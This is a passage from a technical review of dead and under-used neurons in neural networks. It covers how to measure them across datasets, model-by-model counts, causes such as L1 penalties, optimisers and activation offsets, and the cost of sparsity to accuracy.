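The network average can also stay nearly constant while individual layers change. When Wild and Anderson raised the peak learning rate, which sets the size of the training updates, from 0.003 to 0.005, the live fraction of the network went from 69.7% to 69.9%, but layer 0 rose from 13.3% to 19.9% and layer 5 fell from 95.6% to 88.1%. With a learning rate of 0.001, the average improved to 77.2% but layer 2 dropped from 71.0% to 55.8%, which anyone tuning the learning rate by the average alone would have missed.

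A batch of 8,192 tokens is a small sample. A neuron that never fires in it could still fire on up to 0.037% of tokens, or about one in 2,700, so some of the silent neurons probably do fire, but rarely. Rare firing is unlikely to explain the silent neurons in layer 0, though, given how often that layer's live neurons fire.

### Combining datasets

A neuron that never fires on one corpus may fire often on another. The example below gives the number of tokens on which each neuron in a five-neuron layer fired, out of 1,000 tokens of English text and 1,000 tokens of program code.

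| | Text | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Neuron Q | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Neuron R | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Neuron S | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Neuron T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Effective number | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.75 |

On each dataset 40% of the neurons are dead, but only neuron T is dead on both. The average of the two dead shares is 40% whether or not the same neurons are dead each time. A report therefore needs both the dead share on each dataset and the share dead on all of them. The first shows how much of the layer a given kind of input uses, and the second limits how many neurons one could delete without changing any output in the samples.

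Samples of unequal size distort both figures. Suppose the text sample had 100,000 tokens and the neurons fired at the same rates. Neuron S, the most active neuron on code, would have 80 firings out of 16,160. The mean per neuron would be 3,232, and S would count as under-used because it falls below a tenth of that. The dead shares would not be comparable either, because the larger sample gives neurons that rarely fire a hundred times as many chances to do so. If one corpus is small, the simplest solution is to cut the other samples to its size.

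Adding a code sample to a text sample of equal size lowers the share of dead neurons partly because it doubles the number of tokens. Measuring with a second sample of the same text instead of the code can separate this effect from that of the new material. If 40% of neurons are dead on the first text sample, 35% on both text samples, and 20% on the first text sample and the code, the extra tokens account for about 5 percentage points of the fall and the change of material for the other 15.

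This matters more in some cases than in others. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, examined Rnj-1, a language model of 8.3 billion parameters with GELU gates, on two samples of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. They called a neuron dead if its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median and a measure of its share in the training updates was below 1% of the layer's mean. On each dataset, about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead. Of these, 99.7% were dead on all four datasets, so they were evidently not specialised for particular subjects. Most were in the early layers, and beyond layer ten fewer than 0.1% of each layer's neurons were dead.

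A second model in the same study, Laguna-XS.2, is a mixture-of-experts model whose first layer is an ordinary feed-forward block. About 2,340 of that block's 8,192 neurons (28.6%) were dead, and again nearly the same ones were dead on every dataset. Dewulf and colleagues describe these results as preliminary because neither model's training data is public and a test set might lack whatever the silent neurons respond to.

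A comparison of text, code and mathematics can miss differences between human languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) locates neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are tied to particular languages and finds them concentrated in the early and late layers. Some of these neurons could look under-used in a sample that contains only English. The selection method strongly affects which neurons are identified. In one layer, two methods picked 90 and 91 neurons and agreed on only 34.

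Datasets can differ by role, such as questions and documents, as well as by subject or language. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on the vectors that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. It counts a latent as dead only if the latent fires on neither the documents nor the questions. In one configuration, an average of 2,713 of 9,216 latents (29%) were dead. This rule avoids counting latents that fire only on questions as dead, but without separate counts for questions and documents, readers cannot tell how many such latents there are.

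### The layer profile of a sparse 1.5-billion-parameter model

Cetin and colleagues provide the most detailed recent profile of a very sparse language model. Their model has 28 layers with ReLU-gated blocks. Each block takes in 2,048 numbers and has 5,632 hidden neurons, an expansion factor of 2.75. The researchers trained the model on about 30 billion tokens of web text with a mild L1 penalty, then recorded its activations on $2^{20}$ tokens.

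On average, each token activated 29 of a layer's 5,632 neurons, or 0.5%. The first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked around layer 6, in the first half of the network. The position of the peak depends on the penalty, since the same model without one peaked around layer 13. The number of active neurons varied much more between tokens than between layers. In many layers, the maximum for a single token was over ten times the average.

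The mean firing rate of 0.5% includes dead neurons, which pull it down. If a fraction $D$ of a layer's neurons is dead, the live ones have a mean firing rate of

$$\bar r_{\text{live}} = \frac{\bar r}{1-D}.$$

With $D = 0.3$, roughly the share of this model's neurons that are dead, about 3,942 neurons per layer are alive, and each fires on average on 29/3,942, or about 0.74%, of tokens. This average is the better baseline for judging whether a live neuron is under-used.

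The 0.74% is a rough figure for a typical layer, because both the 29 and the 30% are averages across layers. Cetin and colleagues report the number of active neurons in each layer but not the number of dead ones. A layer with an average of 10 active neurons per token could have all 5,632 neurons alive, each firing on about 0.18% of tokens, or only 1,000 alive, each firing on 1%. The low activity in the first two layers could therefore mean that many of their neurons are dead, or that nearly all are alive but rarely fire. In Wild and Anderson's model, the first layer had by far the most silent neurons, but the same may not be true of a different architecture trained with a penalty on activity.

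The same recordings show that the number of neurons a text sample activates depends on its tokens and their positions. Fragments of web links, such as "doi" and "nih", and the stems of contractions, such as "doesn", activated the fewest neurons. Words that carry a lot of information about a passage, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most. The first few tokens of a sequence activated many more neurons than later ones, so a dataset cut into short sequences will look more active than the same text in long ones. Samples should match in sequence length as well as in the number of tokens.

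### Earlier profiles of T5 and OPT

In 2022, Li and colleagues found sparse activations in every layer of T5, which processes text, and ViT, a Transformer that classifies images. The first few and last few layers tended to be denser than those in the middle, whereas Cetin and colleagues saw the reverse at the start of the network. T5 was about equally sparse on its training data and on text held back for evaluation. ViT models trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes were about as sparse as those trained on 14 million images in 21,000 classes.

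These comparisons use the share of neurons active on each input. Two datasets could each activate 3% of a layer's neurons per input and use entirely different ones, so equal sparsity is not evidence that they use the same neurons. Li and colleagues plotted the firing rates of single neurons for only one layer and one corpus of web text, though they said the other layers looked similar.

A year later, by contrast, Voita and colleagues found that dead neurons in OPT were common in the first half of the network and absent from the second half. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. Live neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

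This last pattern is the opposite of Wild and Anderson's layer 0, where few neurons were live and those few fired very often. When a large share of neurons is dead, the live ones can therefore fire either rarely or often, which is another reason to publish the histogram along with the count.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle simple patterns such as individual words, and that there are few enough of these for a wide layer to have neurons left over. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 neurons that detected between one and five particular tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". No layer's detectors covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered over 10,000, because each covered mostly new ones. These detectors are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The choice of corpus also matters, because a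 detector for "weather" will be silent on any sample that doesn't contain the word.

The OPT model with 350 million parameters was the one exception to this pattern, with no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it applies normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before it. The placement of normalisation is therefore a plausible cause, though a single model is weak evidence.

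### Counts for five model families in 2025

More recent model families mostly use smooth activation functions. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted dead neurons in several of these models while studying quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They used five datasets of questions, reviews and comments, and examined the first, middle and last layer of each model. They counted a ReLU neuron as dead if its output was always zero, and a GELU or SiLU neuron as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

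| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These figures are for 16-bit weights. Cutting the weights to 4 bits hardly changed the figures. The first-layer figure went from 23.35% to 23.43% for OPT-6.7B and from 21.51% to 21.46% for Phi-2.

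Singh and Sajjad suggest that Llama, Qwen and Mistral have so few dead neurons because they use SiLU. A smooth activation function is not enough to keep neurons alive, since Phi-2 also uses one and its first layer has nearly as many dead neurons as OPT's. SiLU in particular may still protect them.

Part of the gap between GELU and SiLU may come from the test. GELU's output stays within 0.1 of zero once the pre-activation is below about −1.5, whereas SiLU's does so only below about −3.5. A neuron with a pre-activation of −2 on every token would output −0.05 with GELU and count as dead. With SiLU it would output −0.24 and count as alive, although a constant could replace it in either network.

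The SiLU models also have gated blocks, unlike the other two, so the table cannot separate the effect of the activation function from that of the gate. In those models, the function's output is the gate, which the block then multiplies by $xW_u$, so a neuron with a large gate but a tiny product would count as alive. The counts also cover only three layers per model. Voita and colleagues found dead neurons throughout the first half of OPT, and a similar cluster in, say, the fifth layer of Llama would not appear here.

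Neither gates nor smooth activation functions guarantee live neurons. Rnj-1 has both and still has dead neurons in its early layers. Dewulf and colleagues also trained their own models with SiLU gates and Muon, an algorithm for updating the weights, and found a separate cluster of neurons that received almost no updates and contributed little. Their criteria differ from Singh and Sajjad's, so the counts are not directly comparable, but SiLU evidently does not prevent the problem under every training method.

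ReLU networks differ even more from one another. Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first layer of T5, and Voita and colleagues found none in the 350-million-parameter OPT model. In OPT-6.7B, 23% of first-layer neurons were dead, and in Wild and Anderson's model, 87% of the first layer did not fire over a batch. The activation function determines which test researchers can use and probably explains part of the difference in the 2025 counts, but it cannot explain a range from 0% to 87% among networks that all use ReLU.

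## Finding out why neurons stop firing

Dead neurons in ReLU networks range from none to 87% of the first layer, so the cause must lie in how each network starts out and trains. A useful first step is to count the dead neurons before the first weight update. Neurons that are dead at that point have unsuitable inputs or missing connections, or never rank high enough in a top-k layer. For neurons that die later, the likely causes are a penalty on activity, large or noisy updates, or the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

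### Why a silent ReLU neuron stops learning

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss (the network's error) changes as the weight changes. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, pre-activation $z$, activation $h$ and output vector $v$, the gradients over a set of inputs are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_x \frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[z(x)>0]\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_x h(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y(x)},$$

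where $y$ is the block's output and $\mathbf{1}[z(x)>0]$ is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ is negative on every input, every term in both sums is zero, and neither the incoming nor the outgoing weights change. It makes no difference whether $z$ is −0.01 or −100.

In a block with a ReLU gate, if a neuron's gate is negative before the ReLU on every token, none of the neuron's three sets of weights gets a gradient. The gate's own weights get none for the reason just given. The weights in $W_u$ get none because the gate multiplies their gradient by zero, and the outgoing weights get none because $h$ is zero.

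Smooth activation functions leave some gradient, but the amount differs greatly between them. At $z=-5$ the slope of SiLU is about −0.027 and that of GELU is about −0.000007, roughly 3,700 times smaller. A GELU neuron that far below zero is almost as stuck as a ReLU neuron. This may partly explain why Phi-2, which uses GELU, had so many more dead neurons in its first layer than the SiLU models.

In the agents that Liu and colleagues trained, neurons that had lost their ability to learn did not recover on their own. A dead neuron can still revive if something other than its own task gradient changes its pre-activation $z$. Earlier layers keep learning, which may change the neuron's inputs so that $z$ becomes positive. Random noise added to the weights can also change the direction of $w$.

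Weight decay shrinks weights by a small fraction at each step, even in dead neurons. But shrinking $w$ and $b$ by the same fraction doesn't change the sign of $z$, so the neuron stays dead. Weight decay can revive a neuron directly only if $b$ is positive and isn't decayed. Otherwise it helps indirectly, by shrinking $w$ until a little noise is enough to change its direction.

Some weight penalties are more effective because they change the direction of the weight vectors as well as their length. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses one that pushes the weight vectors in a layer towards right angles with each other. When the vectors of live neurons move, the penalty also rotates those of dead neurons, and some of the dead neurons may start firing again. The paper describes this mechanism as plausible but not guaranteed, and reports that the penalty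 kept ReLU neurons active on changing data.

To confirm that a neuron is in this state, one can log the gradient of the task loss, without penalties or weight decay, with respect to its incoming weights. The gradient should be exactly zero. The neuron's largest pre-activation over the sample, divided by the length of $w$, shows how far it is from firing.

### A penalty on activity

An L1 penalty adds $\lambda h$ to the loss for each activation $h$. Its slope is $\lambda$ however small the activation is, so it pushes a barely active neuron down as hard as a strongly active one. Suppose that the best activation on some input would be $c$ without the penalty, and that the loss rises by $(h-c)^2/2$ as $h$ moves away from $c$. With the penalty, the best activation is

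$$h = \max(0,\; c-\lambda).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a neuron with $c = 0.5$ settles at 0.4, while a neuron with $c = 0.08$ goes to zero. If $c$ is below $\lambda$ on every input, the neuron outputs zero on all of them, and neither the task nor the penalty provides a gradient to change it. A squared penalty would shrink the activations in both examples, but not to zero, because its slope approaches zero as $h$ does.

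In a gated block, the penalty can reduce the product $h$ by shrinking either factor. If only the second factor, $xW_u$, becomes small, the gate is still open and the neuron can recover. Cetin and colleagues traced the dead neurons in their model to the gate, where the corresponding columns of $W_g$ always produced negative outputs.

In that model, the activity and the share of dead neurons both settled after about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps. The learning rate peaked at step 600, so large updates could have killed the neurons instead of the penalty. In a second run, the researchers trained without the penalty for 5,000 steps, which included the learning rate's peak, then gradually raised the penalty to 15 times its usual strength over the next 5,000. They found almost no dead neurons, so large updates alone do not explain the deaths in the first run.

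The delayed penalty also left 108 neurons active per token, compared with 29 in the standard run, and this extra activity may have kept some neurons from dying. The comparison therefore shows that an early penalty is dangerous, but it doesn't show how many neurons a late penalty would kill at the same sparsity.

If the penalty is the cause, the share of dead neurons typically jumps soon after the penalty starts, and most of the neurons that die were weakly active beforehand. Running 1,000 steps with the penalty switched off would test this and take only about 3% of this model's full training time.

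### Large steps and noisy gradients

A single weight update can stop a neuron from firing on many inputs. Suppose the update uses input $x$, learning rate $\eta$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the neuron's pre-activation $z$. It then changes $z$ on any other input $x'$ by $-\eta\, g\,(x \cdot x')$. When all inputs share a large common component, $x \cdot x'$ is positive for nearly every pair, so a large enough step with $g > 0$ lowers $z$ below zero on nearly all of them.

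Small steps can have the same result if they are noisy. Training normally estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the estimate varies from batch to batch. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues point out that this noise moves a live neuron's weights at random, but once the weights cross into the dead region, the gradient is zero and so is the noise.

They model this as a random walk that stops for good when it reaches zero. If the weight starts at a distance $w_0$ from the boundary, the probability that the neuron is still alive after $t$ steps is

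$$P(\text{alive}) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_0}{\sqrt{2\eta t}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. With $w_0=1$ and $\eta t=1$, 68% of neurons survive. Quadrupling the learning rate lowers this to 38%, and so does halving the starting distance.

The model predicts that every neuron eventually dies, but this doesn't happen in real networks. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw the number of dead neurons rise sharply early in training and then level off. They attribute the plateau to the fact that all gradients, including their noise, shrink as the network fits its training data.

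Researchers tested the role of gradient noise in neuron death on a small network with layers of 100, 300 and 10 neurons and 10,000 images of handwritten digits. To isolate the noise, they subtracted the gradient over all the images from the gradient on a single image and trained the network on the difference. About as many neurons died as in normal training, although these updates contained no useful signal.

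Gaussian noise applied to every weight killed far fewer neurons, because it also changed the weights of dead neurons and revived some of them. Restricting the same noise to live neurons made deaths accumulate again. Noise is therefore most dangerous when it stops affecting neurons once they die, as gradient noise does.

In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 3,904 convolutional filters that play the role of neurons, raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch also increased the number of dead filters, with the number of training steps held constant. The effect was not limited to ReLU, since Leaky ReLU and a SiLU-type function also produced inactive filters under a threshold of 0.01. In Wild and Anderson's language model, however, a higher learning rate increased the share of live neurons in the first layer but reduced it in the last.

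Stronger regularisation killed more filters too. Networks like this one rescale each pre-activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiply it by a learned scale $s$ and add a learned offset $\beta$. A filter responds only where the standardised value exceeds $-\beta/s$. If $\beta$ is −0.2 and the standardised values are normally distributed, the filter responds 42% of the time when $s$ is 1 and 0.003% of the time when $s$ is 0.05. A penalty that shrinks $s$ but not $\beta$ can therefore kill the filter. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues penalised only the scales because they wanted to produce dead filters and delete them.

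Over 99% of the filters that died under the Adam optimiser stayed dead, compared with about 75% under stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Most revivals followed a cut in the learning rate, and most of the revived filters soon died again. These percentages come from Sokar and colleagues' overlap measure, which can overstate how permanent the deaths are.

Two short runs from the same starting weights help to show whether noise or step size is causing neurons to die. The first quadruples the batch size at a fixed learning rate, which reduces the noise but hardly changes the average step. The second lowers the learning rate, which reduces both. If only the second run prevents deaths, the steps themselves are too large. In layers with normalisation, listing $-\beta/s$ for each neuron shows which ones have drifted so far that their inputs no longer activate them.

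### The optimiser

Adam, the most common optimiser family, divides a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average $v$ of its square:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Because the division removes the gradient's size, a neuron with a weak, mostly random gradient takes steps about as large as one with a strong, consistent gradient, and the random walk carries it towards the boundary faster. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found noticeably more dead filters with Adam than with gradient descent with momentum, and suggest this as the reason.

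The paper's explanation concerns weights that have had almost no gradient for a while. With the paper's decay constants, 0.9 for $m$ and 0.99 for $v$, a single new gradient moves such a weight by a full $\eta$, however small the gradient is, provided it is well above $\epsilon$. With the common value of 0.999 for $v$, the step is about $3\eta$. The paper says that $\epsilon$ multiplies the learning rate in these cases, but $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, so a larger value makes the steps smaller. That fits the paper's hypothesis that raising $\epsilon$ from its usual $10^{-8}$ would save neurons.

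When a new task begins, Adam's averages $m$ and $v$ still reflect the old gradients. *SingularClip* (2026) lists this among the reasons why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks. If neurons die just after a change in the data, repeating the run with both averages cleared at the change would test whether the old averages are the cause.

Reports about Muon, a newer optimiser, conflict. Some people who train sparse autoencoders say informally that Muon fixed their dead latents. One of them stacked several top-k layers and found that dead latents still increased with the number of layers. Lowering the learning rate cut them to around 3%. Dewulf and colleagues report that Muon causes neurons to die.

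Muon treats the running average of a weight matrix's gradient as a whole. It factors that matrix into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each independent direction, and discards $\Sigma$, so that the update is $-\eta\,UV^\top$. Take a layer with three neurons and two inputs, with one row per neuron:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\\ 0.01 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0.01 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

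The second and third neurons have equally small gradients. Muon makes the second neuron's gradient a hundred times larger because no other neuron has a gradient in that direction. The third neuron's gradient stays small because it has the same direction as the first neuron's. A neuron like the third learns slowly and contributes little, which keeps its gradient small at later steps too. Muon can therefore help one weak neuron but not another, which may explain why the reports differ.

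The problem occurs only when a matrix has more neurons than inputs, as in most feed-forward blocks. If a layer has no more neurons than inputs and its gradients point in independent directions, every row of $UV^\top$ has length 1, so all neurons get equally large updates. Dewulf and colleagues checked this prediction on Laguna-XS.2, whose experts have narrow hidden layers. They found no dead neurons in the experts, but 28.6% of the neurons in the model's one ordinary feed-forward block were dead.

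In their own 340-million-parameter models, the squared row lengths formed two clusters, one near the even share and one near zero. Rescaling the rows to equal length removed the lower cluster. These experiments compare Muon only with modified versions of itself, so they show how Muon can neglect neurons but not whether it kills more neurons than Adam.

Keeping the neurons alive did not always improve the model. At 1.1 billion parameters, the version with simple rescaling averaged 55.5% on eight benchmarks, slightly below Muon's 56.0%. Aurora, which alternates the rescaling with Muon's operation so that the update satisfies both conditions, reached 57.2%.

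One can test a Muon-trained network by computing the squared row lengths of $UV^\top$ at several checkpoints. A short row alone does not prove that a neuron is dead. In the later layers of Rnj-1, Dewulf and colleagues found neurons with tiny updates but large activations, and these neurons may have finished learning.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of the same design on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, a language model, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, another protein model, the share of dead latents fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the autoencoders had the same design, the differences had to come from the activations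 they received.

In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions have large values that barely change from token to token. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets about +10 from it on every token, so it fires on nearly every token. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

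For an average input $\mu$, the pre-activation of latent $i$ splits into a constant and a varying part:

$$z_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

Simon and colleagues measure the balance between the two by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. With random initial weights and roughly normal activations, the share of latents whose pre-activation stays negative on all of $N$ inputs is

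$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. In a top-k autoencoder a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ at least once. This changes the expression to $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, with $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$. The table applies both formulas to an autoencoder that keeps 64 of 8,192 latents.

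| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

The first column can never exceed 50%, because half of random weight vectors point along the offset instead of against it. The top-k rule leaves a much larger share of latents dead, because it selects the few latents best aligned with the offset on nearly every input.

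GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1, while AlphaFold3 has one of about 15. Across 454 model-layer combinations, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and initial deaths was 0.82 for latents that were never positive and 0.89 for those that never reached the top $k$. The formula predicts somewhat too many deaths where activations have heavy tails, because a rare extreme input can activate a latent that would stay inactive if activations were normally distributed.

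Training repairs the damage slowly. The autoencoder subtracts a learned bias from its input, and a latent whose pre-activation is always negative can revive only as this bias approaches $\mu$. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias in experiments on artificial data, these latents stayed dead. When they let it train with $\gamma$ at 5 or less, the bias reached 99% of $\mu$ within about 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it had moved only 50–70% of the way after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead. The live latents also learn to reconstruct the offset, which removes much of the error that would otherwise move the bias.

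The correction is to start the bias at the centre of the activations, which cancels the constant part before training begins. This cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. On a middle layer of ESM3, an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and the corrected bias captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncorrected one with four times as many latents captured 73. The correction changes only the offset, so its success is strong evidence that the offset caused the deaths.

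It failed on one model, the genome model Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Just 4 of the 4,096 independent directions in Evo1's activations account for 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those few can fire. Whitening, which rescales the activations to give every direction equal variance, left no latents dead.

Checking for this cause takes one batch and no training. One normalises each token's activations, computes $\gamma$, and counts the dead latents, first with the bias set to zero and then with it set to the mean. If many latents remain dead after centring, the next check is how many directions hold most of the variance. Simon and colleagues found that centring alone was not enough when the effective rank, a measure of that number, was below about 2% of the number of dimensions.

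Very narrow networks can have dead layers before training begins, even without an offset. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) revisits a network of ten hidden layers with two neurons each, whose output was constant. With symmetric random weights and no biases, both neurons in a layer are off for a given input with probability 1/4. The signal therefore passes through all ten layers only $(3/4)^{10}$, or 5.6%, of the time. In a layer thousands of neurons wide, the chance that all are off is negligible.

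### Units that never win under top-k

A unit in a top-k layer can have a positive pre-activation on every input and still be dead, because $k$ other units always have larger ones. Its gradient is then zero, like that of a silent ReLU neuron, and it can revive only if the winning units change. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, dead units revived within about 200,000 steps as the winning latents reduced their activations. Units cannot revive this way if the weights are fixed.

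Dasgupta and Tosh (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, analyse that case. Their layer has $m$ units with fixed random weight vectors of length 1, and the inputs also have length 1. The unit whose weight vector is closest to the input therefore has the largest pre-activation. If the layer keeps only the largest value and the inputs all lie on a circle within a $d$-dimensional space, only units close to the circle can ever win. There are roughly

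$$m^{1/(d-1)}$$

of them. In four dimensions, a layer of 4,096 units would use about 16, and making it eight times wider would only double that number. The wasted units have nothing wrong with them except that no data lie nearby.

Dasgupta and Tosh avoid this by giving each unit its own threshold, set so that the unit fires on a fraction $k/m$ of inputs. On average, $k$ units are still active per input, but the number now varies between inputs. Firing at this rate doesn't make every unit useful, because a unit far from the data may respond to several unrelated regions. In their proof, Dasgupta and Tosh give such units an output weight of zero.

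Copying units' weights from the data has a similar limit. Asghari and colleagues used randomly chosen training inputs as the weight vectors, so each unit matches at least one input perfectly and should win on that input unless a duplicate ties with it. Learned weights still gave higher accuracy at every width, by 0.65 to 1.68 percentage points. They attribute the gap to the limited supply of distinct training inputs, which forces a wide layer to contain duplicates, so its units are in use but lack diversity.

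A trained layer can also contain latents that almost never fire. In *SynthSAEBench*, latents that fired less than once per window appeared mostly in top-k-type autoencoders with about 15 active latents per input, even with an extra loss meant to revive them. The paper suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

To find out whether the top-k rule is silencing a unit, one can subtract the $k$-th largest pre-activation in the layer from the unit's own pre-activation on each input, and record the maximum over all inputs. If this maximum is negative but the unit's pre-activation is sometimes positive, the top-k rule is silencing it. Doubling $k$ on a copy of the network, without retraining, then shows how many of these units were close to being selected.

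### Neurons that pruning has disconnected

Weight pruning sets individual connections to zero, and enough of it can isolate a whole neuron. *DADP* (2026), a method that removes connections permanently during training, counts a neuron as dead once it has lost either all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. Losing one set leads to losing the other. A neuron without outgoing connections has no effect on the training loss, so its incoming weights get no gradient. Their importance scores then drop to zero, and the next round of pruning removes those weights.

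The paper states that a neuron without incoming connections has zero activation, but this is true only if its bias is zero or negative. With a positive bias, the neuron outputs the same value on every input, so a test for zeros would count it as alive.

The pruning mask, which records the surviving connections, is enough to identify these neurons. Counting the nonzero entries in each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights finds those that are directly isolated, but misses neurons connected only to other isolated neurons. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) describes a check that finds both kinds. It passes a single input of all ones through the network and looks for weights that receive no gradient. Setting every surviving weight to 1 and every bias to zero beforehand prevents an inactive ReLU from being mistaken for a missing connection.

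## Choosing the sparsity level and the width

A developer chooses a layer's sparsity and width before training starts. In a top-k layer with $k$ active units and width $m$, the mean firing rate is $k/m$, so halving $k$ lowers it as much as doubling $m$. The two changes affect accuracy and the number of units in use differently, and most experiments vary only $k$ or only $m$.

### Raising the penalty on activity

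Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight strengths of L1 penalty, from zero to $10^{-4}$. With no penalty, 911 neurons (16%) were active per token. At the strength they recommend, $2\times10^{-5}$, 29 (0.5%) were active and over 30% were dead. At $10^{-4}$, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average, though a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred. The share of dead neurons kept rising with the penalty, which closes the gates of weakly active neurons.

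The dead counts are less reliable at the strongest penalties. If one neuron in 5,632 is active per token, the average neuron fires about 186 times in the one-million-token window. A neuron that fires at a hundredth of that rate has a 16% chance of never firing in the window and being counted as dead, even if tokens are independent. At the recommended penalty, a neuron with a hundredth of the average firing rate would fire about 54 times, so it is unlikely to be counted as dead.

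The paper is inconsistent about when the penalty starts to reduce accuracy. Its main text reports essentially no drop in task performance up to $3\times10^{-5}$, but an appendix table shows average accuracy over seven tasks falling from 46.4% without a penalty to 44.8% at that strength. A version of the model without gates fell slightly more, from 46.6% to 44.7%, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. At $2\times10^{-5}$, neither version lost more than 0.2 points. According to the main text, performance degrades once fewer than 0.5% of neurons are active. The model is almost exactly at that level at $2\times10^{-5}$, so it is probably past it at $3\times10^{-5}$.

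Task accuracy can also hide a small loss of quality. At a penalty of $2\times10^{-5}$, the cross-entropy, which measures the error in predicting the next token, rose from 2.255 to 2.297. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, therefore rose by 4.3%. But the model processed text 17.9% faster than the unpenalised one at $2\times10^{-5}$ and 25.5% faster at $3\times10^{-5}$.

A penalty strength chosen for one model may not suit another. Cetin and colleagues average the activations over all neurons and layers before multiplying by the coefficient, so with $N$ neurons in each of $L$ layers, the penalty on each activation is proportional to $1/(NL)$. Doubling the width at a fixed coefficient halves this penalty, which may be the only reason a wider layer seems less affected by it. When comparing widths, it is safer to adjust the coefficient until the models have the same number of active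 neurons.

The same calculation applies to depth. Cetin and colleagues used the same coefficient for equally wide models with 8 to 38 layers. The push on each activation was almost five times weaker in the deepest model, yet its layers averaged 24 active neurons per token, compared with 39 in the shallowest. Larger models seem to need fewer active neurons per layer, although they also trained on up to four times as many tokens.

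### The accuracy cost of top-k

Asghari and colleagues isolated the effect of sparsity by training a single hidden layer on 121 tabular tasks (73 classification and 48 regression). The layer was between 1 and 256 times as wide as its input. At each width, they compared top-k with ReLU on the same data splits.

For three sparsity levels, they used a statistical test to check whether top-k was less than one accuracy point behind ReLU at the same width. The 90% level passed at every width, and 97% passed from 64 times the input width upward. These results are corrected for testing eight widths. Without the correction, 97% passed from 16 times the input width upward, and 99% passed at 256 times.

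The median deficit at 99% sparsity shrank steadily as the layer widened, from 2.42 points at 4 times the input width to 0.99 at 64 times and 0.35 at 256 times. In regression, top-k came within 0.02 of ReLU in $R^2$, the share of variance explained, only when the layer was at least 16 times the input width, even with $k$ chosen on validation data.

A wider layer can have a smaller percentage of its units active without having fewer active units. With 10% active, a layer 16 times as wide as its input has 1.6 active units per input dimension. With 3% active, a layer 64 times as wide as its input has 1.9, but it has four times as many weights as the narrower one. Widening a layer to make it sparser therefore doesn't necessarily save computation. At any fixed percentage, the number of active units grows with width, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra width or the extra active units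 made sparsity less harmful.

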